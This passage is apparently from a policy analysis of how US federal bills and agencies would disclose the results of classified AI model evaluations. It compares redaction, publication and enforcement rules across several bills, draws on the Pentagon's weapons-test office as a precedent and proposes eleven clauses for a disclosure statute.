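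Companies may also cite the terms of federal testing to justify redactions. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the June order makes all testing subject to nondisclosure requirements. SB 53 lets a developer redact its report to comply with federal or state law, or to protect national security. A nondisclosure agreement is a contract rather than a law, so the agreement alone would be a weak excuse for a redaction. A developer would have a very strong excuse if the result were classified.

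### Three bills in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department and fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing a system without doing so. The programme would offer "standardized and classified testing" and give each developer a formal report. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a plan for regulation with an analysis of the test outcomes, followed by yearly updates, but the public would receive none of these documents.

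The bill labels the tests classified too early, before anyone has designed them or judged what harm disclosure could do. Congress could delete the word "classified" and keep the testing compulsory.

H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a statutory basis. The House Science Committee's June version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's current budget, and let companies volunteer for "classified or unclassified evaluations". The director could publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", which would leave CAISI free to publish only reports on Chinese models.

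The bill would also forbid the centre to release anything a company provides unless the company consents, and would exempt that material from FOIA. Scores produced by government testers may not count as material the company provided, but a company could argue that they reveal something about the model it handed over. A sentence stating that the government's findings are not company information would prevent that dispute. The annual report to two congressional committees would cover the budget, staffing, foreign competition and emerging capabilities, but would not have to include any model's results.

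H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the most detailed of the three. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require large developers to hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own risk plans. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion over three years, would also need a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether those plans were good enough.

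| Question | S. 2938 | H.R. 9363 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the full result? | The developer gets a "formal report"; Congress gets an analysis of outcomes | No one outside the centre has a stated right to it | A new under secretary of commerce gets the verifier's report when the company does |
| What must appear in public, and when? | Nothing | Nothing; the director may publish | A "high-level summary" and a redacted report, within 30 days |
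| Who decides on redactions? | No rule | The director, but companies control what they provided | The developer; the under secretary can review redactions in the verifier's report |
| Must anyone explain them? | No | No | Yes, their "character and justification" |
| Must anyone keep the full text? | No rule | No rule | Yes, for at least five years |
| How does the bill treat classified results? | The testing itself is classified | It allows classified tests but requires no public summary | Congress may receive a classified annex to an emergency order |
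| Who can enforce the duty? | Fines apply to developers only | No one | The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general, against companies |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier sends its report to the under secretary and the company at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. The report must also describe any limits on what the verifier could see.

The bill's checks on redaction are limited. Only federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask the under secretary to review a redaction, so a journalist or a rival company would have to persuade one of them to ask. The under secretary has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was proper, but the bill doesn't require the company to publish a corrected version if it was not. The attorney general could probably sue for one. The bill also exempts the reports and supporting material from FOIA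 once the government holds them.

If a company first releases a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons, it can delay its public report until it first releases the model without those terms. That would suit the "trusted partners" stage of the federal process, but hospitals or banks could be using a model before the public learns about its risks.

The FRONTIER Act has the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 53, and the under secretary could raise that figure but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law.

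### What the FRONTIER Act would have changed in June

The July text would make officials disclose some of their reasoning, but only when they suspend a model. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, though the secretary could renew a final order based on new findings. The secretary would have to send Congress a copy of every order within three days, along with its basis and any technical assessment.

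The public would see less than Congress. The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind an order, and must explain any redactions, but does not have to publish provisional orders. Commerce's June 12 directive against Anthropic lasted 18 days. If it had been a provisional order under this bill, Congress would have known the grounds by June 15. The public would have seen the decision to lift the order but not the order itself. If officials had let the order expire instead, they would not have had to publish anything.

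Anthropic would have been much better off because it could have asked for a hearing at which the secretary had to share "all information on which the Secretary relied" and show that adequate evidence supported the order. That clause makes no exception for classified evidence, but officials would surely claim one. Congress should therefore decide now whether the company gets a summary of that evidence, a representative cleared to see it, or both.

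The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as the loss of technology to China. And if the NSA tested a model and officials let the company release it, the bill would not require the NSA to tell anyone.

### Revisions, outlines and the veto

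The July text would add federal disclosure rules and replace state ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the ones the bill would replace. The bill bars "new substantive obligations", so California could argue that duties already in force are not new.

Trahan's revised summary of November 19 would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This approach is better because a weak federal duty would then add to what Californians can read instead of reducing it. The administration has also opposed state rules. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring published safety plans, and the bill died in the state Senate.

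Also on November 19, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). An outline can show agreement on goals, but the redaction and publication duties will depend on the wording of the bill.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act is part of a campaign for outside oversight of AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for a law that would put independent monitors inside every AI company to evaluate risks, report them and ensure transparency. In October he said he did not trust companies to police themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Monitors inside a company could see failed tests that never reach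 a system card. They would still need the government's permission to read a classified result, so a law on monitors should also specify who can grant them access and whether they can report to Congress.

Senate leaders have discussed a different approach. Reuters reported in September that negotiators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. Companies could go to federal court if the government tried to block a release. The auditors' findings would be government results, which existing disclosure laws do not cover.

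None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

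The new Democratic majorities will make it easier to pass a bill but not to overcome a veto. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules. If every member voted, an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. A narrower reporting duty might have a better chance as part of the annual defence or intelligence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

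### The Pentagon's test office

Congress has already passed a law requiring the government to report the results of its weapons tests. It created the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because legislators doubted the results they were getting from the armed services, which wanted to buy the weapons they were testing. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent. The director has a legal right to the department's test records and can give the secretary an opinion without any other official's approval.

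For each major weapon, the director must report whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon may not start full production until the secretary and the congressional defence committees have received these findings. The director also sends an annual report to Congress and the secretary at the same time. The secretary can comment on the annual report but cannot rewrite it before Congress receives it.

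An AI statute should copy the separate requirement to certify that the test was adequate. Suppose the NSA's software had crashed in six of Model B's ten attempts. An official asked only whether the model broke in could truthfully write "no". If the official also had to certify that the test was adequate, they would have to mention the crashes or make a false statement to Congress.

The rule on full production is harder to copy because it governs the Pentagon's decision to spend its own money, not a company's decision to sell its own product. If no AI company could release a model until Congress had a report, a slow agency could hold up the whole industry. Congress could instead apply the rule to the government's decisions, so that a restriction expires after, say, 30 days unless the agency has delivered its report.

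Officials can also withhold unclassified findings. In early 2022 the office issued its annual report in a public edition and a fuller one marked "controlled unclassified information", a label for unclassified material that agencies still restrict. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained the fuller edition and accused the office of hiding the extent of the F-35 fighter's problems.

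The law has to require the AI agency to publish its report. If it asks only for an "unclassified report to Congress", the agency could keep the whole text from the public without classifying any of it, because officials can restrict an unclassified report without finding that disclosure would damage national security. There is a fair argument for a restricted edition. A list of a fighter's unrepaired weaknesses could help an enemy even if each weakness seems minor, and legislators may get more detail if the office does not have to publish all of it.

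A disclosure law also has to fund the work it requires. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that the office duplicated work elsewhere in the department. Its legal duty to report remained in place.

### Clauses for a complete statute

A law covering classified AI evaluations from the first test to a court case would need the following clauses. Each has a drawback, and some objections are strong enough to justify changing the wording.

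1. The law covers every federal agency and White House office that uses an evaluation of a commercial model to decide whether to restrict it, clear it or give selected partners early access. The president's lawyers will say that this interferes with intelligence work. Congress can meet much of that objection by exempting tests that an agency uses only to plan operations against foreign targets.

2. The agency numbers each evaluation when it begins and publishes the list every three months. An entry could reveal an unannounced product, so until release it should give only the number and the month. Earlier evaluations go on the list too.

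3. Within 30 days of finishing an evaluation, the agency sends the full report to the commerce, intelligence and armed services committees that oversee the work, and gives their cleared staff access to the logs. More readers mean a greater risk of leaks. The agency could send working attack techniques to the intelligence committees alone, while all the committees receive the scores, the threshold and the dissents.

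4. The agency publishes a summary within 30 days after it restricts a model or the developer releases one that it has tested. The law lists the required contents, such as the number of attempts, the safeguards, the threshold and the disagreements. Testers may object that a fixed date forces them to publish before they understand a result. They should be able to label a summary provisional and correct it later, but not to postpone it.

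5. Officials may remove only classified passages, reusable test items, trade secrets and private details about individuals. They must mark each gap and give the reason. The objection is that harmless details from several summaries could together reveal a secret. Officials may sometimes be right about that, and should then have to explain the combined danger to the reviewer in the next clause.

6. A reviewer outside the agency compares a random sample of summaries with the full reports and publishes the result. This costs money. Ten reviewers at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $2.5 million a year, a quarter of the Commerce testing centre's present budget. Congress should therefore fund the reviewers separately, so that checking the tests does not reduce the number of tests.

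7. The agency keeps the report, test plan, software settings and logs for at least ten years, and publishes a fingerprint of each report. Storage is cheap, since a billion tokens of text take up only about four gigabytes. The serious objection is theft, because the archive would hold attacks that worked. The agency should store those separately and could delete a working attack once the reviewer has confirmed what it did.

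8. Scores and thresholds become public after two years unless the agency's head gives the committees a written reason for a specific extension. Officials will call this interference with the president's control of secrets, and may cite *Egan*. But Congress has already required the declassification review or summary of significant surveillance-court opinions, and the clause leaves officials a way to protect a technique still in use.

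9. A developer gets the gist of any finding against its model and ten days to identify trade secrets in the draft summary. It can't veto the government's own findings, and no FOIA exemption for company material covers them. As long as testing is voluntary, companies may respond by refusing to take part. If too many did, Congress would have to choose between compulsory testing, as in S. 2938, and a narrower summary that companies would accept.

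10. Testers, contractors and cleared company staff may tell the oversight committees that a summary is false, whichever agency classified the material. Officials will fear that employees will use this route to leak secrets or to settle policy disputes. The protection should therefore apply only to disclosures to cleared committee staff, through a secure channel that the agency's head cannot close or delay.

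11. Anyone may ask a federal court to order the publication of an overdue summary or to review a redaction. The strongest objection is that judges know little about cyber weapons and should not overrule the president on what is dangerous. A judge doesn't need that expertise to see that a deadline has passed or that a required item is missing. For disputed redactions, Congress could let judges read the full text privately, as they can under FOIA. The June order gave no one a right to sue, and a statute without this clause would leave the public just as dependent on the officials it was meant to bind.
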